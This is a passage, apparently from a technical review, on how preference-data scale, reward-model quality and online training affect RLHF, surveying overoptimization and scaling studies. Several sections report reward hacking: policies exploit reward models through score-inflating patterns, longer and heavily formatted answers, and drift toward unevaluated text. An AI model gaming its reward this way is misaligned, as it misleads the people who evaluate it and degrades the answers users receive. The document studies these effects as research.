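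The theory predicts slow growth, but the exact gain from ten times more data depends on the overlap factor p, which nobody has measured. The largest N, 8,192, corresponds to a K of about 8. If p were 1, K would become the tighter limit at around 1,500 comparisons, and the gains should stop growing there. They kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, which fits the theory only if p is below about 0.5%. With p at 0.5%, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons would raise the limit by about 20% instead of 10%.

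The experiment also differs from how developers train chatbots. The researchers collected all the labels offline and never updated the model, since best-of-N and tilting only select or reweight answers it has already written. The proof assumes that researchers choose pairs without knowing the rewards, so it doesn't cover systems that use earlier labels to decide what to ask next, or the gains that Google DeepMind projects for online exploration.

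### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

Gao and colleagues did forecast the effect of collecting new labels in rounds during training. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, their formula adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, and going from three to four only 0.29βd. New labels would reduce the fall in quality described by β but not the waste from random noise.

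Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold judge, a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round added 1,000 comparisons between answers from the latest policy.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below that of the starting policy. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence when each policy started from the original model. As in the forecast, most of the improvement came early, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Every variant tested still showed some overoptimization after the fourth round.

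The best variant trained each new reward model on the labels from every round so far. Its advantage came partly from having more data, since four rounds produced only 4,000 comparisons. But reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, so newer labels were more useful than the same number of old ones. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one, except with the larger reward models.

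Results depended heavily on where each round started. Restarting from the original model was safest. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, early damage persisted. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model had new data. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies brought steady improvement but didn't recover the worst runs. The OpenAI forecast assumes that a policy continues from where it stopped. That may work if each step is short, but a developer who has already trained past the peak can't count on new labels to undo the damage.

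### The same peak with DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the setting that keeps the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

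Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With looser settings, policies peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves well when GPT-4's win rate replaced the gold score, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so when trained with IPO.

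A likely cause is that DPO's training objective depends only on the answers in the preference pairs. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, any policy that keeps them equal minimizes DPO's loss. It could give each a probability of 50%, or give each 1% and put the other 98% on an answer C that no rater has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability toward text that nobody has evaluated.

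More preference data therefore doesn't automatically help, even without a reward model. Developers also can't rely on training statistics to decide when to stop. Among policies of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately a policy ranked the preference pairs and how often its summaries won.

### Whether a gold judge errs as people do

These curves help predict human preferences only if optimization changes people's ratings and gold judges' ratings in similar ways. OpenAI's human ratings of summaries show the same rise and fall, so the general shape is not an artefact of the method, but the peak may still come at a different point.

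In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same training methods with preferences from 16 crowdworkers, from a pool of 13 simulated raters, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. The simulated raters were built from different models and prompts, and the researchers reversed their training labels at random a quarter of the time. With the crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell as proxy reward increased, and the simulated pool reproduced this pattern. With GPT-4 alone, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 selection looked much better than reinforcement learning, although the crowdworkers' ratings favored reinforcement learning.

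GPT-4 did about as well as a crowdworker on the usual measure of a judge, agreeing with the majority of crowdworkers roughly two-thirds of the time. But it was far more consistent. A crowdworker's choice differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while GPT-4's choices differed from its own majority only 10% of the time. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce worse reward models, which policies then overoptimize sooner.

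This is a problem for experiments with exact labels, including those of Gao and colleagues and the best fits from 2026. Their curves peak even though the judge is perfectly consistent, probably because the reward models are too small to reproduce its judgments. With people, inconsistency seems to be part of the cause. The curves can look alike and still peak at different distances. The noisy runs by Aouad and colleagues are more realistic, but their noise is independent across pairs, so it averages out as data grows, unlike a taste that most raters share.

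*AlpacaFarm* also shows that a gain scored by simulated raters can disappear when people judge. Reinforcement learning on the simulated raters' labels raised the policy's win rate against an OpenAI model from 37% to 47% when those raters judged. When people judged, the starting model won 44% and the trained policy won 43%, even though this simulator had best reproduced the human curve. Training on labels from GPT-4 alone gave 50% with people, and training on the crowdworkers' own labels gave 55%. The simulation was much better at ranking training methods. Its ranking of methods trained on simulated labels almost exactly matched the human ranking of methods trained on human labels.

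The gold judge in the 2026 experiment was trained on human ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built it from about 32,000 comparisons covering general, scientific and coding requests, each rated by at least three annotators. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded pairs on which even those differed widely, and left ties out of training. The judge therefore learned mostly from cases where people agreed, and its exact labels give a winner even where real users would be split.

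The judge also strongly favors longer answers. On a test where one answer in each pair contained a planted error, it chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise. This fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer, and to 54.9%, barely above chance, when the wrong answer also had headings, lists and bold text. Reward models trained on the judge's labels can pick up the same bias. If they then select long, heavily formatted answers, the gold score may rise even when the answers contain more mistakes, and the experiment would count this as a real gain. People like longer answers too, but there is no evidence that their preference is as strong.

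Gold judges may also share errors with the models they grade. In the 2022 experiments, the judge, the reward models and the policies all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warned that the strong correlation between reward models might not carry over to people. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that LLM judges from all four model families it tested favored answers from their own family. The 2026 experiment avoids this overlap, since its judge is based on Llama and its answers come from Qwen. But according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), errors that a model learns by grading its own answers can also fool judges from other families.

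Gao and colleagues named the mismatch between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work, because an experiment that defines the gold judge as correct can't detect it. For example, when the reward model could choose from 30,000 answers to their riddle, it picked one about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold judge scored this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge".

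## What larger preference datasets bought in standard training

Developers can expand their training data with more preference pairs, more prompts or more answers to each prompt. Only the preference pairs need labels. The logarithmic law for data applies only to preference pairs, because extra prompts and answers contain no new information about what people prefer.

### More prompts and more answers per prompt

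In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied these quantities separately. Most of their policies started from GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The reward model learned from preference pairs for chat and from right-or-wrong labels for math and code.

The policy first trained on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on math and coding tests rose quickly early on and then barely moved.

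Increasing the number of answers per prompt also helped mostly over the first few answers, with the largest improvement between one and four. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy on five knowledge and reasoning tests was 50.7% before reinforcement learning, 52.3% after training with four answers per prompt and 53.0% with 16. A 32-billion-parameter reward model achieved 53.5% with four answers, so enlarging the reward model raised accuracy more than quadrupling the answers did.

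The results differed on AlignBench, the only test of general chat. The policy's score fell significantly with 16 answers per prompt, and the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference labels.

Adding data for the reward model kept helping for longer. In a separate math experiment, the researchers trained reward models on up to 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each, then used them to pick the best of several answers. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions, and new questions helped more than the same number of extra solutions to old ones. But the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about data on people's preferences.

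Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for a policy with 200 billion parameters.

### Five million new prompts at ByteDance

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same plateau with far more data. They added five million prompts, mostly from open sources, to the million they already had, and trained a policy with about 25 billion parameters on the combined set. Its overall test score was 37.7, the same as with the original million alone. Scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

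To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference and gave it a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For math and logic problems, the reference was a correct solution. For tasks such as creative writing, it was the best of several answers from the supervised model, as chosen by an ordinary reward model. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, apparently beating answers that were meant to be close to ideal. The researchers read its answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. This reward hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

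How soon reward hacking began depended on how the answers were graded. On coding tasks, where a program ran the policy's code against tests, scores improved throughout training. Scores on answers graded with correct solutions as references improved until about step 2,800, while scores on answers graded without references began to fall after about step 2,100.

The policy's answers also became less varied during training. Shen and colleagues note that retraining the reward model between rounds can reduce reward hacking but doesn't restore this variety. When a policy writes nearly the same answer every time, the reward model has few different answers to score.

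They traced part of the problem to the reward model. For each prompt, they collected five answers and measured how much editing would turn one into another. Without a correct solution to compare against, the reward model detected large differences between answers but gave almost no signal about small ones. The researchers think that learning these coarse differences early, mainly from creative writing and role-play, makes it harder for the policy to learn finer ones later.

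To address this, they kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards, adjusted for task type, on the theory that these were harder to learn and harder to hack. They also trained on code first, then added math, then everything else. With these changes, answers to creative prompts stayed more varied than in the baseline. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead made the policy worse.

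The recipe scored higher than training on the original million prompts on the harder of two automatic test sets. The score rose from 23.9 to 25.1 for the 25-billion-parameter policy and from 34.0 to 35.4 for a 150-billion-parameter policy. Selecting prompts accounted for 1.1 of the larger policy's 1.4-point gain.

Human evaluators also preferred the new version of the larger policy, scoring it 67.6 overall against 64.4 for the baseline. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would arise about 1% of the time. The 3.9-point gain in science and math was statistically significant, but the gains of 2.5 points in creative writing and 1.6 in following instructions could have been due to chance.

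The gain therefore held with people, but the clearest evidence comes from questions with right answers. In one published example, a genetics problem about fruit flies, the baseline wrongly includes short-winged flies among the long-winged parents and gets the wrong ratio, while the new policy gets it right. An AI judge and a person can easily agree about an improvement like that. The study gives much weaker support for a gain in open-ended writing, where people's tastes matter most.

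### More preference pairs for the reward model

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and found that quantity alone did very little to improve reward models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on a reward model trained only on a small starting set. A reward model trained on almost all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

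A reward-model benchmark consists mostly of answers already labeled as better or worse, and the score is how often the reward model matches those labels. To improve on these benchmarks, Liu and colleagues had people check a small share of the pairs under strict rules, which required them to look up factual claims with a search engine and have code run before choosing. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. In each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for new pairs resembling those the current reward model got wrong, a rough version of the active label selection in Google DeepMind's experiment. This produced about a million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered the rest without more human help, leaving 26 million.

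Most of the gain from filtering came from human guidance. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the unchecked pairs scored 72.2. Filtering by language models without human examples raised this to 74.2, and filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0. Reversing the labels that the checks had found wrong brought it to 83.0. Careful annotation also helped. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while labels made under the full rules added 3.2. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 pairs from the curated set beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

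The researchers also used their reward models to train policies, which they tested on four chat benchmarks scored by LLM judges:

| Reward model used in training | Score on reward-model benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-V2, 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
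| Skywork-V2, 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

With both starting models, reward models that ranked higher on benchmarks produced better policies, but the policies improved by less than the benchmark scores did. Replacing the earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model with the new 8-billion-parameter one added 14.6 points on reward-model benchmarks, 6.5 points for the Llama policy and 3.3 for the Qwen policy.

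The project checked the reward models against human judgments, but no person compared the policies' answers. On pairs kept out of training, the best reward model tested agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the model matches human preferences on ordinary answers, but not on answers that a policy has learned to write for the reward model. The LLM judges might also share errors with the language models that labeled much of the data.

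The choice of benchmark also affects which data looks good. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on 100,000 votes from Arena alone. It scored 69.4 on the benchmark of real human preferences, higher than a model trained on any other single dataset, but its average across all seven benchmarks was 61.7, well below the leaders. A developer choosing a single dataset by average score would have rejected the Arena votes, even though the model trained on them was the best at predicting what people chose.

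*WorldPM* (2025) reports a similar split at a larger scale, in preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on about 15 million examples from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size increased. Only the larger models improved on questions of fact. Performance on subjective preferences, which were collected from a limited number of people or AI systems, showed no scaling trend.

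The forum data was still useful as a starting point. Fine-tuning *WorldPM* on human preference datasets with 7,000 to 800,000 examples improved the preference model's performance by more than 5% on many of the 20 tasks tested. The flat subjective scores may partly reflect the tests, since a model of what forum users like in general can't be expected to match the tastes of a few raters. In that case, more posts from the same forums wouldn't help, because they would contain the same users' preferences.

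### Learning rewards from web pages

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained a reward model without preference labels. They split passages of math text from the web in two and trained the model to score each opening's true continuation above continuations from other passages. In a batch of 32 passages, each opening has one right continuation and 31 wrong ones, which makes 992 comparisons.

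Training on just 11 million tokens of math text raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark, by up to 7.7 points, and accuracy on math by up to 16.1. Safety scores also rose by up to 8.3 points, even though the text was about math. Large gains required plausible wrong continuations. When the researchers cut passages only between sentences, the wrong continuations tended to come from unrelated texts, and the average gain was just 0.8 points. Their best reward model, with 7 billion parameters, still scored only 57.0 on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on curated data.

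Fan and colleagues then trained policies with GRPO and checked their answers to math problems. Accuracy on the MATH test rose from 26.8% to 42.0% for a 3-billion-parameter policy. It rose to 39.9% in a control that used the same reward model before it was trained on the web text, so the web training added only about two points. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 43.7%, compared with 42.8% for the control. The policies did get better at finding the right answer, but this is almost no evidence of whether people would prefer their replies in conversation.

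### Why fresh answers help when the labels stay the same

Online training against a fixed reward model uses the same human labels as offline training, so its advantage needs explaining. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations using 770-million-parameter policies and an 11-billion-parameter gold judge.

One possible explanation for the gap between online and offline training was that an online policy learns from a wider range of answers. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, but nearly closed the gap on the fourth, Arena data. Slight shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the policy needs to learn from answers roughly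 like those it currently writes.

Higher-quality answers didn't close the gap either. When both answers in each pair came from a finished online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. It did better when at least one answer came from the starting model, even though that model's answers were usually worse.

The offline policies did learn their task, identifying the better answer in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs. The online policies stayed at about 50% but still wrote better answers. Offline training often reached its accuracy by making both answers in a pair less likely, the rejected one more so, which doesn't determine what the policy will write instead.

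The last two explanations were the training objective and the size of the policy. Training the policy to imitate the better answer in each pair left a gap on most datasets. Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

### Offline, semi-online and online runs at Meta

If answers from a slightly outdated policy are good enough, a developer can save time by generating them in large batches. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that wrote the answers. They updated it only before training in offline runs, every few steps in "semi-online" runs, and after every step in online runs. A fixed reward model scored the answers to chat prompts.

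The results below use GPT-4o as the judge. AlpacaEval reports a win rate corrected for answer length, and Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Two column headings in the paper's main results appear to be swapped, so the figures here follow the labels the paper uses where it repeats those results.

| Training on chat prompts | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 |
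| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 |

These large gains required only 1,000 prompts, which the policy went through about 47 times. In this experiment, the recency of the answers mattered far more than it would have if prompts had been the scarce resource.

Math answers can be checked without an LLM judge. In separate runs on math problems with known answers, accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.7% with online DPO. Updating every 100 steps did just as well, at 58.9%. Fresh answers therefore do help, at least where a program can verify them. With GRPO, using more than eight answers per math problem didn't improve results further, much as in the earlier work on GLM4-9B.

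The chat gains are harder to trust. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the AlpacaEval win rate of online DPO rose from 27.3% to 83.1%, a gain of 56 points. With GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, as the judge, the same policy gained 31 points. Under GPT-4o, it even beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, by 62.8 to 43.5, although it lost on Arena-Hard. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

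Answers also grew longer during chat training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of each policy to test, and AlpacaEval also corrects for it, but neither correction accounts for other traits that both a reward model and an LLM judge might score highly. No human raters compared the answers. Training on chat and math together prevented the damage, scoring 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Evidently, a reward based on correct answers can keep a policy useful while it also learns from a less reliable reward.

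### Judging is easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* offers a more general explanation of why a reward model helps. In principle it shouldn't, because a reward model can't contain more information about preferences than the pairs it was trained on, and the answers the policy generates add none.

The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it produces the same policy as offline training directly on the preferences. In the simplest version, there is no starting policy to stay close to, and each answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that some policy gives it. Finding the rewards that best explain the raters' choices is then the same problem as finding the policy that best explains them. Reinforcement learning makes each answer's probability proportional to e^reward, which is the probability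 that this best-fitting policy already gives it. The proof requires perfect optimization and reward models that can represent exactly the same preferences as policies can.

In practice, online training scored higher than offline training. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, using the same preference pairs and number of training steps for each method. GPT-4o preferred the offline DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time, and the online policy's 56.1% of the time. A second pass of offline training raised the offline policy's rate to 52.2%, while online training from the same starting point raised it to 59.3%.

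The proposed reason is that recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. A fairly simple rule may be enough to tell good summaries from bad ones, and a model can learn that rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline training has to search among all policies, including many that fit the labeled pairs but write poor answers elsewhere.

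Tang and colleagues' results fit this account. Their preference models identified the better answer in 70% to 90% of training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. Since the networks were the same size, if the preference models are simpler, it must be because they learn a simpler rule. If the account is right, online training should also help less on tasks where writing a good answer is about as easy as recognizing one.

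This can be a problem with human preferences, though, because the very simple rule "longer is better" predicts many raters' choices. A reward model that learns simple rules easily may learn that one before anything subtler, and online training will then optimize the policy for longer answers.

### Gains and who judged them

The table gives one main result from each study. Arrows run from the baseline's score to the new one.

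| Study | Data | Baseline | Gain | Judge | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 16 answers per prompt | Supervised model | 50.7% → 53.0% | Tests with known answers | None |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 million prompts plus a tenth of 5 million | Original million prompts | 34.0 → 35.4 | Automatic tests | Yes: 64.4 → 67.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 26 million pairs | Llama policy trained with earlier 8B reward model | 31.6 → 40.9 | LLM judges | Reward model only |
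| *WorldPM* | About 15 million forum examples | Fine-tuning without forum training | Over 5% on many tasks | Preference benchmarks | Result is for the preference model |
| Fan and colleagues | 11 million tokens of web text | Untrained reward model | 39.9% → 42.0% | Math answers | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Four public preference datasets | Offline training | Higher peak win rate | Gold judge | None |
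| Lanchantin and colleagues | 1,000 chat prompts | Offline DPO | 39.4 → 62.8 | GPT-4o | None |
| *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* | Reddit summary pairs | Offline DPO | 49.7% → 56.1% | GPT-4o | None for this result |

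## Google DeepMind's online training experiment with simulated raters

Because extra preference data brought only modest gains in standard pipelines, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a different algorithm could use it better. Their algorithm, published in March 2026, updates the policy after every 64 labels and uses a measure of uncertainty to choose which answers to label next. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. They projected that one million labels would match a billion used offline. A reward model replaced human raters in both training and the final test.

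### The setup

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. It had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The researchers sampled 202,000 prompts from an internal collection covering topics such as writing, coding, summarization, math and science. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

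The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It drew each label at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, so an answer with a 73% chance of winning would lose about one comparison in four.

When generating answers for labeling, the policy sampled each token from its five most probable ones so that two answers to the same prompt would differ. In the final evaluation, the trained policy and the baseline, which was the policy before preference training, always chose the most probable token. The win rate was the simulated rater's average probability of preferring the trained policy's answer.

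### Four training algorithms

The researchers compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Who writes the answers for labeling | When the reward model learns | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in | Two random answers |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | From scratch, every 400 batches | Two random answers |
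| Online | Current policy | After every batch | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | After every batch | The most uncertain pair out of 16 |

All four use the reward model to update the policy in much the same way. Given answers A and B to one prompt, the strength of the update to A is

signal for A = P(A chosen over B) − 1/2

where the probability comes from the reward model. If A has a 73% chance of winning, training raises the probability of A with a signal of 0.23 and lowers the probability of B with a signal of −0.23.

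Each update is restrained by a KL penalty on the policy's distance from a moving average of its own recent parameters, rather than the usual distance from the starting policy. Because the average follows the policy, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves from the starting policy.

For the offline baseline, the researchers saved a copy of the policy every 160 updates and kept the one with the highest win rate on the prompts reserved for choosing settings, which partly protected the baseline against training past its peak. Periodic training works better with shorter stages, but each stage requires training both models again from scratch.

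The online algorithm avoids these restarts. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 answers and the simulated rater compares two of them. The reward model learns from the 64 labels and then scores all 16 answers to each prompt. The policy learns from the labeled pair and from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It then writes 16 answers to each of another 64 prompts, which the rater does not label. For these prompts, the policy learns from the answers the reward model scores highest and lowest, and from the second-highest and second-lowest.

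The comparison with offline training therefore measures more than the effect of fresh labels. For every 64 labels, the online algorithm updates the policy on 512 answers, many of them selected for a large difference in score, while the offline algorithm updates it on 128 randomly sampled answers. Some of the saving may come from training the policy more on each label. The two online algorithms are easier to compare with each other, because they update the policy in the same way and differ mainly in how they choose pairs for the rater.

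Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online algorithm. The result fits the earlier argument that learning to judge answers is easier than learning to write them.

### Preventing late collapse

Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then deteriorate sharply. Developers could return to a copy saved before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but in the DeepMind experiment both remedies led to lower win rates. The researchers instead added a small positive constant, ε, to every signal:

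signal for A = P(A chosen over B) − 1/2 + ε

They call this an *affirmative nudge*. Suppose the reward model gives A a 60% chance of winning and ε is 0.02. The signal for A changes from 0.10 to 0.12, and the signal for B changes from −0.10 to −0.08. If the two answers are equally good, both signals change from zero to 0.02, so training makes both answers slightly more likely.

With the nudge, the collapse didn't occur and the learning rate could stay high. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why it works. One possibility is that, without it, the signals for each pair cancel out, so training lowers the probabilities of the policy's own answers as strongly as it raises them. Some of the probability removed from a rejected answer can then go to text that no reward model has scored. Offline DPO has a similar weakness. The nudge shifts training towards answers the policy already writes.

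### Choosing the pair to label

The other additions help the algorithm choose which two of the 16 answers to show the rater. A single reward model isn't enough for this. When it predicts a 50% probability that one answer is better than another, the two may be equally good, in which case a label adds little information, or the model may have had too little training data to predict which is better.

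To separate these cases, the researchers attached an *ensemble* of 100 small scoring networks to the reward model. All of them use the same internal representation of the answer, so together they added well under 5% to the model's parameters. Each member adds the output of a network with fixed random weights to that of a network trained on the labels. The fixed networks make the members' scores differ from the start. Training brings the scores together for answers similar to ones the rater has already compared, while scores for unfamiliar answers stay spread out.

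Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member predicts the probability that the first answer wins, and the algorithm picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. If all 100 members predict 50%, the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, so a label would show which half was wrong.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which disagree, so a preference label helps the reward model learn how to read the comment.

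The published example of a better answer is a multiple-choice problem that asks how far someone walked at 10 km/h, given that they would have gone 20 km further in the same time at 14 km/h. The offline policy sets up the right equations but makes an arithmetic mistake, gets 33.33 km and answers that none of the options is correct. The policy trained with exploration gets the right answer, 50 km, in two short steps. Most people would prefer its answer, but Asghari and colleagues chose their examples to be simple and extreme, so this one doesn't show how often such improvements occur.

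### From a tenfold to a thousandfold gain

All three alternatives had much higher win rates than offline training for the same number of labels, and information-directed exploration did best. The tenfold saving is a measured result. To project the saving at larger scales, the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to the win rates of offline training and of exploration:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

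Here n is the number of labels and w(n) is the win rate. The curve passes through 50% when n equals a, and b determines how quickly the losses shrink as n grows. If b were 0.1, ten times as many labels would remove about a fifth of the losses.

The projection depends mostly on the ratio of the two exponents. For the two win rates to be equal, the number of offline labels must grow in proportion to n raised to the power of b(exploration)/b(offline), where n is the number of labels exploration uses. When n increases 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million, the matching number of offline labels increases 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to one billion. The ratio must therefore be log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2.

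If the gain at 20,000 labels stays fixed at ten, other ratios give very different results at one million:

| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels needed to match one million | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 |

A 10% error in the ratio would change the projected gain to about 430 or 2,300. Such errors are easy to make because the curves extend far beyond the data. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one label each, so the exploration curve extends at least five times past the largest possible run, and the offline curve 5,000 times past it.

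A thousandfold saving in labels can also correspond to a fairly ordinary difference in quality. Suppose exploration with 20,000 labels and offline training with 200,000 both win 70% of comparisons, and the offline exponent is 0.1. With one million labels each, exploration would win about 87% and offline training about 74%. The saving looks enormous because the offline curve is so flat that offline training would need a billion labels to reach 87%.

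The fitted curve also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. To follow it, a model's reward lead over the baseline must eventually grow in proportion to log n, which is faster than the square-root law allows for labels collected in advance. If offline training follows that law or levels off, it may never match exploration at one million labels. The saving would then be more than 1,000-fold, or even infinite, but only because offline training had stopped improving.

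### What theory says about exploration

Recent theory gives some support to the idea that the gap should widen. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a simplified policy that learns from batches of its own answers. If a batch is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to the ideal one. Its next answers are then more like the ideal policy's, so labels on them are more useful and the error shrinks again. They prove that the number of labels needed to reduce the error to ε grows with log(1/ε), whereas for offline learning it grows with 1/ε² in the worst case. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would double the labels needed online and multiply those needed offline by 100.

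*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that a simple method can be enough, without a deliberate search for uncertain answers. A *greedy* learner trains the policy on its current estimate of people's preferences, without adjusting for uncertainty. Theorists had usually added a bonus for uncertain answers, because a greedy learner might never try an answer that it wrongly scores as bad. The paper shows that the KL penalty prevents this by keeping every answer's probability within a fixed factor of its starting value, so the policy still tries each one occasionally. As a result, *regret*, the total quality lost during training, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, the bound for general preferences includes that fixed factor, which is about 22,000 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1.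 The guarantee may therefore be of little use at the scale of real experiments.

Kang's *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a stronger result by counting only whether the reward model ranks the best answer first. If the best answer leads all others by a fixed margin, the total quality lost by greedy online training stays bounded no matter how long it runs. But under the same conditions, the expected error of offline training also falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a thousandfold difference. The margin is a strong assumption for open-ended prompts, which often have many nearly equal answers.

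Exploration can waste labels if it targets the wrong uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one good answer and two equally bad ones. An existing method that rewards uncertainty keeps sampling the bad answers because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one. But the method then compares the bad answers with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With a reward range of 1 and β at 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays poor for about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

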